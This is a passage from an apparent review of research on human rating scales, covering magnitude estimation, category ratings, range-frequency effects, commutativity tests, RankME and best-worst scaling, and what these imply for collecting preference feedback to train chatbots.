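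Michael Birnbaum, who led much of this work, went further than Torgerson and argued that the one relation people perceive between two stimuli is a difference. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, explain why with a map. We can't say how many times as far east Philadelphia is as Denver unless we first choose a zero point for "eastness". Distances already have a zero, so we can say what the ratio is between the distance from Denver to Philadelphia and the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia. If sensations are like positions on a map, people can't judge their ratios, but they may be able to judge ratios of the differences between them.

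Hagerty and Birnbaum tested this by asking 23 students to judge ratios and differences in likeableness between people described by single adjectives, such as "sincere" or "cruel". The students also compared one pair of adjectives with another, for example by stating how many times as large one difference in likeableness was as another. Their "ratio" and "difference" judgements put single pairs in nearly the same order, but their judgements of ratios of differences followed the pattern expected of real ratios of differences. A model that subtracted likeableness values within each pair could account for all six tasks with a single set of values, while a model in which people judged ratios of likeableness could not.

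This result favours cardinal feedback based on differences over feedback based on ratios. Mean reward is meaningful only if differences in reward are comparable, and these students seem to have been able to compare differences even though they could not judge how many times as likeable one person was as another. Raters may therefore be better at judging that one improvement is twice as large as another than that one answer is twice as good as another. However, the evidence comes from the median judgements of a small group, and adjectives are much simpler than chatbot answers.

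Critics questioned whether the experiments could have detected a second operation. Birnbaum (1980) recounts that Rule and Curtis simulated judges who used two operations and argued that researchers could mistake the resulting data for data from judges who used one. Rule and colleagues later obtained results that conflicted with Birnbaum's, but Mellers and colleagues counted at least 13 differences between the two experiments, too many to tell what caused the conflict. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) reviewed the question and concluded that people seem to use one operation for most kinds of stimulus, with occasional exceptions. One exception they cite involves distances on a mental map, where Birnbaum's theory predicts that people can judge both ratios and differences.

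### Range-frequency theory

A category rating also depends on the other items in the batch. Allen Parducci, a psychologist, proposed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to predict this effect. The theory combines two habits. Raters tend to divide the range between the lowest and highest items into equal parts, one for each category. They also tend to use every category equally often. The rating is a compromise between the two:

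J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and F is the share of the batch below the item. The weight w is often close to one half. On a scale from 1 to 7, the predicted rating is 1 + 6J.

An item midway in the range has an R of 0.5. With equal weights, if 80% of the batch lies below it, J is 0.65 and the rating is 4.9. If only 20% lies below it, J is 0.35 and the rating is 3.1. The rating differs by almost two categories, even though the item and the best and worst items in the batch are the same.

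Such shifts don't change the order of items within a batch, but pooling ratings from different batches can reverse it. Suppose a slightly better item, at 0.6 of the same range, appears in a batch where 25% of the items are below it. Its predicted rating is 3.55, well below the 4.9 that the midway item got in the first batch.

The theory also predicts that evenly spaced items will get unevenly spaced ratings. Suppose people rate squares from 1 to 5. The squares come in five evenly spaced sizes, and the batch of 25 contains many small squares and few large ones.

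| Size of square | Number in batch | Rating from range alone | Rating from frequency alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Second | 7 | 2 | 3.29 | 2.64 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Largest | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The frequency column comes from putting five squares in each category. For example, five of the ten smallest squares get a 1 and the other five get a 2, so their mean is 1.5. In the mixture, the step is 1.39 between the two smallest sizes and 0.5 between the two largest. Raters spread out the crowded part of the range and compress the sparse part. A batch with many faint stimuli will therefore produce a flattening curve even if people perceive the stimuli as evenly spaced. This is one reason Hagerty and Birnbaum expect the curve between category ratings and magnitude estimates to vary between experiments.

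If the theory holds for chatbot answers, improving the chatbot will lower the ratings of its mediocre answers, because raters will see them among better ones. In experiments, people gave the range more weight when the presentation drew attention to the ends of the scale. Showing raters fixed examples of very poor and excellent answers might therefore make ratings more stable, but it would not remove the influence of the other answers in the batch.

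### Biases in magnitude estimates

The range of stimuli also affects magnitude estimation, which Stevens advertised as free of such context effects. Mertens and colleagues report that wider ranges produce smaller exponents, and that a review by the psychologist E. C. Poulton attributed 30% of the variance in published exponents to the range. This would happen if people tend to use the same span of numbers whatever they are shown. In the extreme case, someone who always uses numbers from 1 to 100 will produce an exponent of 1 for lights that span a hundredfold range of luminance and 0.5 for lights that span a ten-thousandfold range. Exponents also tend to be larger when the reference lies in the middle of the range than when it lies near one end. Exponents for loudness alone have varied from 0.24 to 0.85 between experiments.

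The range of stimuli can affect comparisons as well as numerical ratings. An earlier researcher had used magnitude estimates to infer which tones people judged equally loud, and found that these matches depended on the range of intensities. The researcher suspected a bias in how people chose their numbers. Schneider and Parker therefore removed the numbers, had people choose which of two pairs of tones differed more in loudness, and found the same effect. At least part of it must arise before people turn their impressions into numbers, so a format without numbers won't necessarily prevent it.

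Exponents also differ greatly between individuals. For loudness as a function of sound intensity (the energy the sound carries), they have ranged from about 0.15 to 0.60. If one tone has ten times the intensity of another, a listener at the low end calls it 1.4 times as loud and a listener at the high end calls it 4 times as loud. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether these two people hear the tones differently or only use numbers differently. Averaging the logarithms of the answers removes differences in the unit people choose but not in their exponents, so the listener with the larger exponent has four times as much influence on the average gap between the tones. A single listener's repeated judgments of one tone also vary, typically with a standard deviation of 20% to 30% of their mean.

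People also prefer round numbers. In *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, answers to estimation questions clustered on values such as 100, 200 and 300 when people gave a number, but not when they marked a position on a scale. A freely chosen number is therefore less precise than it appears, and a slider avoids this problem.

Mertens and colleagues examined another difficulty caused by the layout of the number scale. If the reference light is rated 10, ratings for darker lights must fit between 0 and 10, while ratings for brighter lights have no upper limit. A light one-tenth as bright gets a 1, only 9 below the reference, while a light ten times as bright gets a 100, which is 90 above it. People who think in differences rather than ratios will hesitate to go that high. When the scale was reversed so that small numbers meant bright lights, 20 participants rated the brightest lights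 more extremely and the darkest less extremely, as this hypothesis predicts.

In a second study, 34 participants first said whether a light was brighter or darker than the reference, then used numbers above 10 to say by how much. The relation between luminance and judged brightness was close to a straight line, whereas standard magnitude estimation typically gives an exponent of about 0.3. The studies were small, but they suggest that some of the curvature in Stevens's law for brightness comes from how people handle numbers. A rater who scores chatbot answers numerically against a reference answer faces the same lopsided scale.

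Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, conclude from the literature that the supposed advantages of magnitude estimation over category ratings are highly questionable. They also criticise category ratings for coarse steps, random error, context effects and raters' avoidance of the extremes.

### Testing whether people can judge ratios

Researchers used magnitude estimation for decades without directly testing its central assumption. Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist, supplied the missing tests in 1996. Looking back, Narens (2006) recalls that in 1985 many theorists of measurement thought such direct methods had unsound foundations. His tests use magnitude production, in which a person adjusts a stimulus until it seems, say, twice as strong as a standard. Two conditions matter most:

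- *Commutativity* requires that doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result leads to the same tone as tripling first and then doubling. If it holds, along with some technical conditions, people's adjustments are consistent with an underlying ratio scale.
- *Multiplicativity* requires that doubling and then tripling leads to the same tone as making the original six times as loud in one step. If it fails, the number words in the instructions don't have their mathematical meaning, even if a ratio scale exists.

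Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested both conditions on ten people, including themselves. The participants adjusted 1,000 Hz tones through headphones, starting from standards that were mostly at 40 and 55 decibels, and made each type of adjustment 15 times. Starting from 40 decibels, one typical participant reached 86.5 by doubling the loudness and then tripling it, and 86.9 by tripling it first. The same person reached only 81.9 when asked to make the tone six times as loud.

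Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests across the group, and multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. For the seven participants whose results the researchers averaged, the two-step adjustments produced tones about 5 decibels louder than the single sixfold adjustment did. On the standard loudness scale, where an increase of 10 decibels doubles the loudness, that makes the tone about 40% louder. The two-step tones were even louder than those people produced when told to make the standard seven times as loud. In a control experiment with two of the participants, the researchers found that making two adjustments instead of one did not cause the difference.

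The results constrain how stated numbers can relate to loudness. In Narens's theory, a person who follows the instruction "p times as loud" produces a tone for which

loudness of the new tone = f(p) × loudness of the standard

Taking the number at face value means assuming that f(p) = p. The failure of multiplicativity rules out both this and a power function such as f(p) = p^β, since 2^β × 3^β equals 6^β. A developer who used the logarithms of magnitude estimates as rewards could tolerate a power function, because it would multiply every logarithm by the same constant and so change only the unit. The distortion in this experiment changes the relative spacing of the logarithms. Ellermeier and Faulhammer calculate that the two-step adjustments would correspond roughly to an instruction of "nine times as loud".

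In 2005, Karin Zimmer had listeners reduce a tone to a given fraction of its loudness, instead of adjusting it to a multiple. Their adjustments were again consistent with a ratio scale, but the stated fractions could not be read as true numbers. In a second experiment, she looked for a function to convert the stated fractions into consistent ones. For most of the seven participants, no strictly increasing function worked. A developer therefore can't count on correcting people's numbers with a curve, even one fitted to each person separately.

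Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, report that in later studies of brightness, circle size, tone duration and pitch intervals, most people again satisfied commutativity, while multiplicativity often failed. In their own experiment, 13 people adjusted sounds and lights, and commutativity within a single sense failed in only 2 of 26 tests. However, a Bayesian analysis favoured commutativity by more than three to one in only 10 of the 26, so the positive evidence was weaker than the low number of failures suggests.

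Ellermeier and Kattner also asked participants to make a sound "twice as loud as the light is bright", which uses one sense as the standard for another. Commutativity failed in 9 of 26 such tests. Sequences that went from sound to light and back also ended about 4 to 6 decibels lower, on average, than sound-only sequences with the same numbers. Ellermeier and Kattner suggest that people start from different internal reference points when they switch between senses, even if they judge both on a common scale. Raters may have a similar problem when they compare improvements in answers to very different prompts.

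Commutativity can't settle the dispute between Stevens and Birnbaum. If people understand "twice" and "three times" as two fixed steps up an interval scale, they will reach the same tone in either order, because addition is also commutative. A ratio scale can then be constructed from their adjustments even though they never judged a ratio. Ellermeier and Faulhammer leave open whether people can distinguish ratios of sensations from differences.

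### Training people to use the same numbers

Constrained scaling is meant to reduce differences between people's ratings by teaching them a standard scale before and during the task. A participant judges a training stimulus, such as a tone, and then sees its number on the standard scale. Test stimuli come without this feedback, and the aim is for people to apply the learned scale to them instead of inventing their own.

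*Cognition and Psychological Scaling* (Boring, 2004) reports 15 short experiments with the method. It significantly reduced the variation in people's judgements of coloured lights compared with magnitude estimation. An equal mix of training and test trials worked best, and training stimuli with known intervals between them worked better than ones that were only in order. People who learned the scale with one sense applied it to stimuli for another. The experiments ran adequately on ordinary computers and didn't require a soundproof room.

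Two of the experiments used tasks closer to judging chatbot answers. In one, people rated the visual appeal of web pages, and constrained scaling was more sensitive than magnitude estimation. In the other, people rated the subjective value of money, and individuals differed considerably. The same dollar amount from two people may therefore reflect preferences of different strength in Whitfill and Slocum's method.

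Boring claims unmatched reliability for the method, but greater reliability doesn't make the scale valid. The experimenter chooses the numbers that people learn, so a group trained on a badly spaced scale could reproduce the bad spacing very consistently. Range effects also remained when people transferred the scale from one sense to another. A developer who trains raters on answers with official scores would face the same problem, because whoever assigned the scores would have set their spacing.

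### From loudness to the quality of an answer

Habits such as preferring round numbers or reusing a familiar range probably carry over to rating answers, because they come from how people use numbers rather than how they hear tones. Researchers can test for context effects much as they do with tones, by showing the same answer in two different batches and comparing the ratings. If people can't use "six times" consistently for a pure tone in a quiet booth, there is little reason to take the phrase literally when they apply it to an essay.

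Loudness experiments can't show how people combine several qualities into one judgement, because a tone can vary in intensity alone. An AI system's answer can be accurate but unfriendly, or clear but incomplete, and raters may weigh these qualities differently. Acoustic engineers face the same problem when they study the quality of complex sounds. Zimmer and Ellermeier (2003) warn that asking people directly about complex attributes can yield data of unknown validity, dimensionality and unit, and they recommend simple preference judgements instead. Raters may still weigh the qualities differently when they state a preference, but they don't have to invent a unit for the combination.

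Quality also lacks a natural zero. Silence is the zero for loudness, but a blank reply isn't the zero for quality, because it is better than a reply that gives a dangerous drug dose. "Twice as good" therefore has even less foundation than "twice as loud". The gap between two answers does have a zero, when they are equally good, so the task that Hagerty and Birnbaum's students managed is at least meaningful for answers.

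Feelings are a closer comparison than tones, because no instrument can measure how pleasant something is. Reisenzein and Junge measured emotions by asking people only which of two differences in intensity was larger, then using a statistical model to work out the scale. They report that the resulting values were much more precise than ordinary ratings and appeared to meet central conditions for an interval scale, though the method takes more effort and doesn't suit every situation. It also relies on people being able to tell by introspection how strongly they feel something. Introspection may work for judging how pleasant an answer is to read, but a rater can't use it to check whether the drug dose in the answer is correct.

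## Experiments with magnitude estimation of texts and search results

No instrument measures how acceptable a sentence is, how relevant a document is to a search, or how natural a generated text sounds. So researchers who tried magnitude estimation on such material couldn't plot people's numbers against a physical measurement, as Stevens did with brightness. They could only check whether the numbers stayed the same on repetition, how clearly each format separated items that ought to differ, and whether the results matched experts' judgments. These checks don't establish accuracy, because a format that compresses the differences among good items would do so every time, and experts may share the raters' biases.

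### The case for magnitude estimation in linguistics

Theories of grammar predict which sentences native speakers will accept, and for decades linguists tested these predictions mostly against their own intuitions. In 1996 Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace argued in the journal *Language* that linguists should collect acceptability judgements in controlled experiments, and that magnitude estimation was the best way to do it.

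The three linguists objected that category scales lose small differences, whereas magnitude estimation always allows another number between two numbers. They wrote that ordinal scales were "too low in the series" of scale types to capture what readers could report. To demonstrate the method, they used it to detect fine differences in how acceptable Italian speakers find "have" or "be" as the auxiliary with different classes of verb. According to the University of Edinburgh page on the method, the results are highly replicable within and across speakers.

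Supporters of magnitude estimation knew that acceptability has no physical measure, and they proposed cross-modal matching as a substitute. People judge the same items in two ways, for instance by giving numbers and by drawing lines. If the two sets of responses match, the pattern doesn't come only from people's habits with numbers, but both sets could still misrepresent acceptability in the same way.

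Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, considered whether judgments of sentences follow a law like the one relating perceived loudness and brightness to physical intensity. Such a law needs a measure of the sentence to replace physical intensity. A linguist could count the grammatical rules a sentence breaks, but that count depends on a theory of grammar, and two violations do not necessarily amount to twice as much as one.

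### Do magnitude estimates carry more information?

*On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (Weskott and Fanselow, 2011) tested the claim that category scales lose information. German students judged sentences whose word order was either normal or unusual. Putting the object before the subject is grammatical in German but sounds odd out of context. If a format carries more information about this effect, word order should explain a larger share of the variation in the judgements.

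In the first two experiments, one group gave yes/no judgements of whether the sentences were acceptable in one session and rated them on a seven-point scale in another, two weeks apart. A second group gave yes/no judgements and magnitude estimates. Each group had 48 students according to the description of the procedure, but the description of the participants lists only 48. Each experiment used eight sentences, mixed with 102 others. In the third experiment, 24 new students judged three word orders both on the seven-point scale and by magnitude estimation.

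Before the analysis, Weskott and Fanselow divided each magnitude estimate by the number for the reference sentence and took the logarithm of the result. The table gives the percentage of variance that word order explained.

| Experiment | Yes/no | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct object moved | 95.3 in both groups | 95.8 | 98.1 |
| 2: indirect object moved | 91.0 and 83.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
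| 3: three word orders, averages by sentence | not used | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| 3: three word orders, averages by participant | not used | 79.3 | 54.4 |

Magnitude estimation did slightly better than the seven-point scale in the first two experiments. Weskott and Fanselow regard the figures as equivalent, and with only eight sentences per experiment, a gap of two to four percentage points is weak evidence of an advantage. The percentages are high because they describe averages over many students, which cancel out most individual variation. Single judgements varied much more. Ratings of the object-first sentences in the first experiment had a standard deviation of almost 2 on the seven-point scale.

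The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against magnitude estimation. When Weskott and Fanselow averaged each student's judgements separately, word order explained far less of the variation in the magnitude estimates than in the category ratings. The gap came from the most unusual order, with the direct object before the subject, because students differed widely in how much lower a number they gave it. Weskott and Fanselow suspect, but call it speculative, that this happened because students could choose any number, whereas a seven-point scale limits how far apart two people's answers can be. The students may also have disagreed about how bad the sentences were, but the same 24 people gave both sets of judgements, so that disagreement should have affected the category ratings too, unless the ends of the scale hid it.

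Averaging also weakens the original argument about lost information. Weskott and Fanselow point out that the mean of four yes/no judgements can take five values. The mean of four seven-point ratings can take 25 values, since the ratings can add up to any whole number from 4 to 28. A coarse scale can therefore show small differences between items if several people judge each one, or if one person judges several items of the same kind. Much preference data for AI systems lacks this benefit because only one person judges each answer.

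### Do readers judge ratios of acceptability?

In magnitude estimation, readers are asked to give a sentence twice the reference sentence's number if it is twice as acceptable. The linguist Jon Sprouse questioned whether this instruction makes sense in *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, an analysis of about 20 earlier experiments. Acceptability, like the quality of an answer, has no obvious zero point, so each reader has to make one up.

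The ratios readers report depend on where they place zero acceptability. Suppose two readers agree that a sentence is four steps better than the reference. The first places zero two steps below the reference, which puts the reference at 2 and the sentence at 6, so she calls the sentence three times as acceptable. The second places zero four steps below the reference, which puts them at 4 and 8, so he calls it twice as acceptable. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this difference, because the readers' zeros differ, not their units.

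Sprouse tested a consequence of this account. If the numbers were true ratios, changing the reference sentence would multiply all of them by the same factor. For example, a sentence judged twice as good as one reference should be judged four times as good as another reference that is half as good. Sprouse found that results with one reference did not predict results with another. Readers also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. They seem to have judged partly by category, treating the reference as a boundary between good and bad sentences.

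In 2011 Sprouse applied to sentences the kind of test that Ellermeier and Faulhammer had applied to tones. His paper, *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation*, reports that commutativity, the more basic of the two requirements, does not hold for acceptability judgements, although it mostly held for loudness. A developer therefore has less reason to take "twice as good" literally for a chatbot's answer than "twice as loud" for a tone, though the result may not carry over exactly from isolated sentences to answers.

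Even if readers can't say how many times better one sentence is than another, their numbers can still be useful, because they may put the sentences in a sensible order and show roughly how far apart they are. Reliability comparisons test how well readers do this compared with those who use other formats.

### Reliability on 300 sentences

The most thorough comparison is *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, by Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018). They had crowdworkers judge 150 pairs of sentences that linguists had published as contrasts between an acceptable and an unacceptable construction. Each of the four groups had 127 to 137 people after exclusions. Two groups used a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Good" and also chose between random pairs of sentences. The other two used magnitude estimation, with the reference fixed at 100, and chose between the members of the published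 pairs. One group of each kind repeated its judgements after a distracting visual task, and the other was a fresh sample of people.

The magnitude estimation groups first had to practise estimating line lengths, and couldn't continue until their estimates were close to the correct values. Their results are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the instructions.

Every format gave reliable average scores, but magnitude estimation was less reliable than the five-point scale. Its reliability fell most when new people replaced the original ones, which suggests that people used the numbers differently. Langsford and colleagues tested this by standardising the logarithms of each person's numbers. This narrowed the gap in reliability between repeated judgements by the same people and judgements by new people, so differences in how people used numbers caused much of the noise.

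The table shows what a linguist would have concluded about the 150 pairs. A missed contrast is a pair in which neither sentence was rated significantly better. A changed verdict is a contrast that was significant in one round but not in the other.

| Out of 150 pairs | Five-point scale | Magnitude estimation, standardised | Magnitude estimation, logarithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed contrasts | 24 | 35 | 44 |
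| Changed verdicts, same people | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Changed verdicts, new people | 17 | 21 | 28 |

The first two columns give the fair comparison, because Langsford and colleagues standardised the five-point ratings as well. Magnitude estimation still missed more contrasts. Across all the methods they tested, the differences in missed contrasts were statistically significant, but the differences in changed verdicts were not. No verdict in the full sample switched from favouring one sentence to favouring the other, so a linguist using magnitude estimation would have missed more contrasts but would rarely have been misled.

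Standardising is reasonable here because each person judged a random selection from the same 300 sentences. If raters judged different kinds of material, standardising would erase real differences, as it would with the dollar amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's method.

Langsford and colleagues also used Thurstone's approach to calculate a scale from the choices between random pairs. This scale agreed with the five-point ratings about as closely as either method's results agreed with its own results from new people. They conclude that using five buttons added little structure to the results. This is some of the best evidence that averaged category ratings can have nearly equal intervals, although it depends on Thurstone's assumptions and concerns single sentences, with about 18 ratings each.

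Magnitude estimation may also take longer. In the groups that did the tasks only once, sessions with magnitude estimation averaged 31 minutes and sessions with the five-point scale averaged 21 minutes, for the same number of judgements. The two types of session also contained different choice tasks, and only one included the practice with lines, so the rating format may not explain the whole difference.

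### Relevance of search results

Search engine research offers a test closer to comparing AI models, because the judgements are used to rank competing systems. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped found in 1992, research groups run their systems on the same set of topics. Assessors judge the relevance of the systems' top-ranked documents, and the organisers use these judgements to score and rank the systems. A researcher can replace the judgements with ones collected in a new format and see how the ranking changes.

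In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Maddalena and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers use magnitude estimation to judge the relevance of 4,269 documents on 18 TREC topics. On average, documents that experts had put in higher relevance categories received higher numbers. But the ranking of search systems varied substantially with the kind of judgement used to evaluate them. Researchers often measure such changes with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. Without ties, a tau of 0.6, for example, would mean that 80% of pairs keep their order, so among 20 systems, 38 of the 190 pairs would swap places.

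Judgements that agree on average can still rank systems differently because magnitudes give more weight to outstanding documents. Suppose system X returns two documents with magnitudes of 100 and 5, while system Y returns two with magnitudes of 30. If assessors only record whether a document is relevant, and the document at 5 doesn't qualify, Y wins by two relevant documents to one. If the score is the sum of the magnitudes, X wins by 105 to 60. Neither ranking is wrong, since they reflect different assumptions about what users value. Similarly, training on raw magnitudes would reward a model more for a few brilliant answers than training on category ratings would.

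The variation in rankings doesn't show how much the format matters, because crowdworkers and official assessors would probably have produced somewhat different rankings even on the same scale. It also doesn't show which ranking is closer to what users want. That would require evidence about how well people did with each system's results.

In follow-up work, *Cheap IR Evaluation* (Roitero, 2020) replaced the unlimited numbers with a 100-level scale and compared it with magnitude estimation, binary judgements and four-level judgements on measures including agreement with TREC, the ranking of systems and judging time. One concern was that workers might run out of values. A worker who gives the first document a 100 can't give a higher score to a better one later, and a worker who has used 70 and 71 can't put a document between them. Magnitude estimation avoids both problems, which arise almost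 immediately on a four-level scale.

The comparison favoured the 100-level scale over the coarser scales and over magnitude estimation. The 100-level scale usually left workers room to place a document between two earlier ones, and it was a familiar kind of scale that didn't require them to invent their own numbers. Someone who prefers ten levels can use multiples of ten. The result suggests that the benefit people hoped to get from magnitude estimation comes from fine gradations, which a scale with fixed ends can also provide. It doesn't contradict the findings on sentences, where five or seven categories were enough, because in those studies many people judged each item or each type of item. Studies of the number of scale points address this more directly.

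Roitero also examined ways to convert judgements from one scale to another, such as from 100 levels to four or two. A researcher can later reduce a 100-level scale to four levels by choosing where to divide it, but can't recover 100 levels from four.

### RankME and the effect of seeing outputs side by side

Researchers also need to rank systems that generate text from data. Given that a restaurant called The Wrestlers is cheap and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5, for example, such a system has to produce a sentence that a person might write. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, proposed a form of magnitude estimation in which a rater sees several systems' outputs for the same input together and gives each one a number. They report that this made ratings significantly more reliable and consistent than traditional methods did.

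RankME differs from an ordinary category rating in two ways, since the rater uses free numbers and also sees competing outputs. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs four conditions:

| | One output at a time | Several outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Ordinary category rating | Category ratings side by side |
| Free numbers | Ordinary magnitude estimation | RankME |

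If letting raters choose any number caused RankME's gains, ordinary magnitude estimation should also beat ordinary category ratings, but the studies of sentences found no such advantage. Weskott and Fanselow found magnitude estimation at best about equal to category ratings, and Langsford and colleagues found it less reliable. The side-by-side display is therefore the more likely source of RankME's gains, and category ratings shown side by side might achieve much of the same improvement. This evidence is weaker than a direct test would be, because it applies findings about sentences to a different kind of material.

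Langsford and colleagues' results also show that seeing two sentences together makes the difference between them easier to notice. When people chose between the two members of a published pair, 11 of the 150 contrasts went undetected, compared with 24 on the five-point scale. Showing several items together doesn't seem to be enough if they are unrelated, as were the seven sentences on each page of the magnitude estimation task. RankME instead shows different attempts at the same task.

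Showing two sentences together can also mislead people. In 14 of the 150 pairs, people chose the sentence that linguists had marked as worse, while none of the rating methods gave that result in more than two pairs. For example, people preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt", the version that linguists accept, when they saw both, but not when they rated each sentence separately. Langsford and colleagues suggest that the contrast drew attention to the one word that differed, and that people responded to the strong association between "green" and "leaves". The same problem could arise when people compare two nearly identical chatbot answers, if a single striking word decides their choice.

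### RankME in the E2E challenge

The E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for systems that turn facts about restaurants into text, used RankME on a large scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports that 17 institutions submitted 62 systems, and that the human evaluation covered 20 of them and a baseline. Crowdworkers saw the outputs of five systems for the same input and scored them on a continuous scale. They judged naturalness and overall quality in separate tasks. They didn't see the input facts when judging naturalness, so a fluent sentence with a wrong price could still score well.

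*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 sets of five scores for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. Five scores without ties give the order of ten pairs of outputs, whereas choosing the best and worst of four outputs gives the order of five pairs. The naturalness scores could therefore yield more than 42,000 comparisons.

The organisers then ranked the systems with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate video game players from match results. It uses only the order of the five outputs, so a score of 200 against 100 counts the same as 110 against 100. This protects the result from raters who use bigger numbers than others, and from screens on which a mediocre output looks good because the other four are poor. The competition therefore tested the value of ranking outputs side by side rather than that of magnitudes.

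Even with this much data, the ranking was coarse. SHEFF2 was the clear winner for naturalness and SLUG for quality, but 13 systems tied for second on naturalness and 11 on quality. Each system had received about 1,000 naturalness scores on average, so more raters might not have separated the tied systems by much. Systems that filled in handwritten templates came last for naturalness, while no type of system clearly prevailed on quality, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

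Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues later used the rankings as data for a neural network that could rate one output or pick the better of two (*Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation*, 2019). For each pair, two copies of the network scored the two outputs, and training penalised the network unless the better output scored sufficiently higher. This is close to how developers train a reward model on comparisons. The researchers also made artificial pairs by damaging outputs to different degrees and trained the network to prefer the less damaged one, which raised its accuracy on the challenge's rankings by 4%. As in the competition itself, the network learned from these pairs only which output was better, not how far apart the raters' numbers were.

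## Experiments that set rating scales against comparisons

Langsford and colleagues found that people notice a difference between two sentences more easily when they see them together. But comparing items can take many more judgements than rating them, so a fair test has to measure how reliable each method's scores are for the same effort. Two researchers at the National Research Council Canada ran such a test in 2017, using best-worst scaling for the comparisons.

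### How best-worst scores work

*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) traces best-worst scaling to work by Jordan Louviere in 1991. By picking the best and the worst of four items, a rater settles five of the six pairs. After many such judgements on different sets of four, a researcher can score each item with the formula in *You are an expert annotator* (2024):

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

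If raters see an item 80 times and pick it as best 44 times and as worst 4 times, its score is (44 − 4)/80, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1. This simple counting gives results close to those of more elaborate statistical models.

The spacing between scores can come entirely from ranks, even though the scores look like measurements on an interval scale. If all raters agree on the order of a large pool of items and the sets of four are drawn at random, an item that beats a share x of the pool is the best of its set with probability x³ and the worst with probability (1 − x)³. Its score is the difference between the two, so an item better than 60% of the pool scores 0.15 and one better than 90% scores 0.73, regardless of how large the real difference between them is. As with the Bradley-Terry model, only disagreement among raters adds information about distance.

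### Best-worst scaling against a nine-point scale

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases that combined such words with a negation ("nothing wrong"), a modal verb such as "might", or an adverb such as "very". Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For the best-worst version, the researchers made 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term in eight sets. Ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each set. Each method produced just over 64,000 annotations.

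Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the ratings. The gap was wider with five or fewer annotations per term, which is common in practice. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the annotations the rating scale needed. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.93 with all the data but at 0.85 with three annotations per term, so the choice of format matters more when there are fewer annotations.

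Phrases showed much larger differences in reliability.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All phrases | 1,586 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute this pattern to linguistic complexity. Narrow ranges probably explain part of it, because positive phrases with a negation are mostly mild, and small errors can change the order of items with similar scores. This difficulty applied to both formats, but best-worst scaling worked far better. Several answers to one chatbot prompt may also be close in quality, so this part of the experiment is the most relevant to RLHF.

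When workers rated 180 terms a second time, minutes to days later, they gave a different rating in 37% of cases, and in those cases the two ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. The inconsistency grew with the time between ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran this check only on the ratings, so it doesn't show whether workers' best-worst picks are more consistent.

A best-worst annotation takes more work than a single rating, since the worker reads four terms and makes two choices. To reach a reliability of 0.95, the rating scale needed ten ratings per term and best-worst scaling three annotations per term. Because each best-worst annotation covers four terms, workers read each term 12 times. Best-worst scaling still saves effort with single words, which take almost no time to read, but most of the saving would disappear with chatbot answers that take a minute each to read, unless raters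 had to read all four answers anyway. Until 2017, according to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, language researchers had used best-worst scaling only on words and short phrases.

### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had specialists in Chinese painting rate and compare the same works. The study used 150 paintings in three categories (landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds), with five experts for each category. Each expert first rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique, and after a two-day break compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each dimension, with ties allowed. Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W in the table is 1 when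 all the experts give the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an expert and the panel's consensus (range across experts) | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Agreement among the five experts (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between two random halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |

The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their mean ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among their ratings ranged from 10% to 81%. These differences persisted even though all of the experts had studied example paintings for each level and could look at the examples again while rating. An expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s gives many paintings the same rating and has a large influence on the panel's average.

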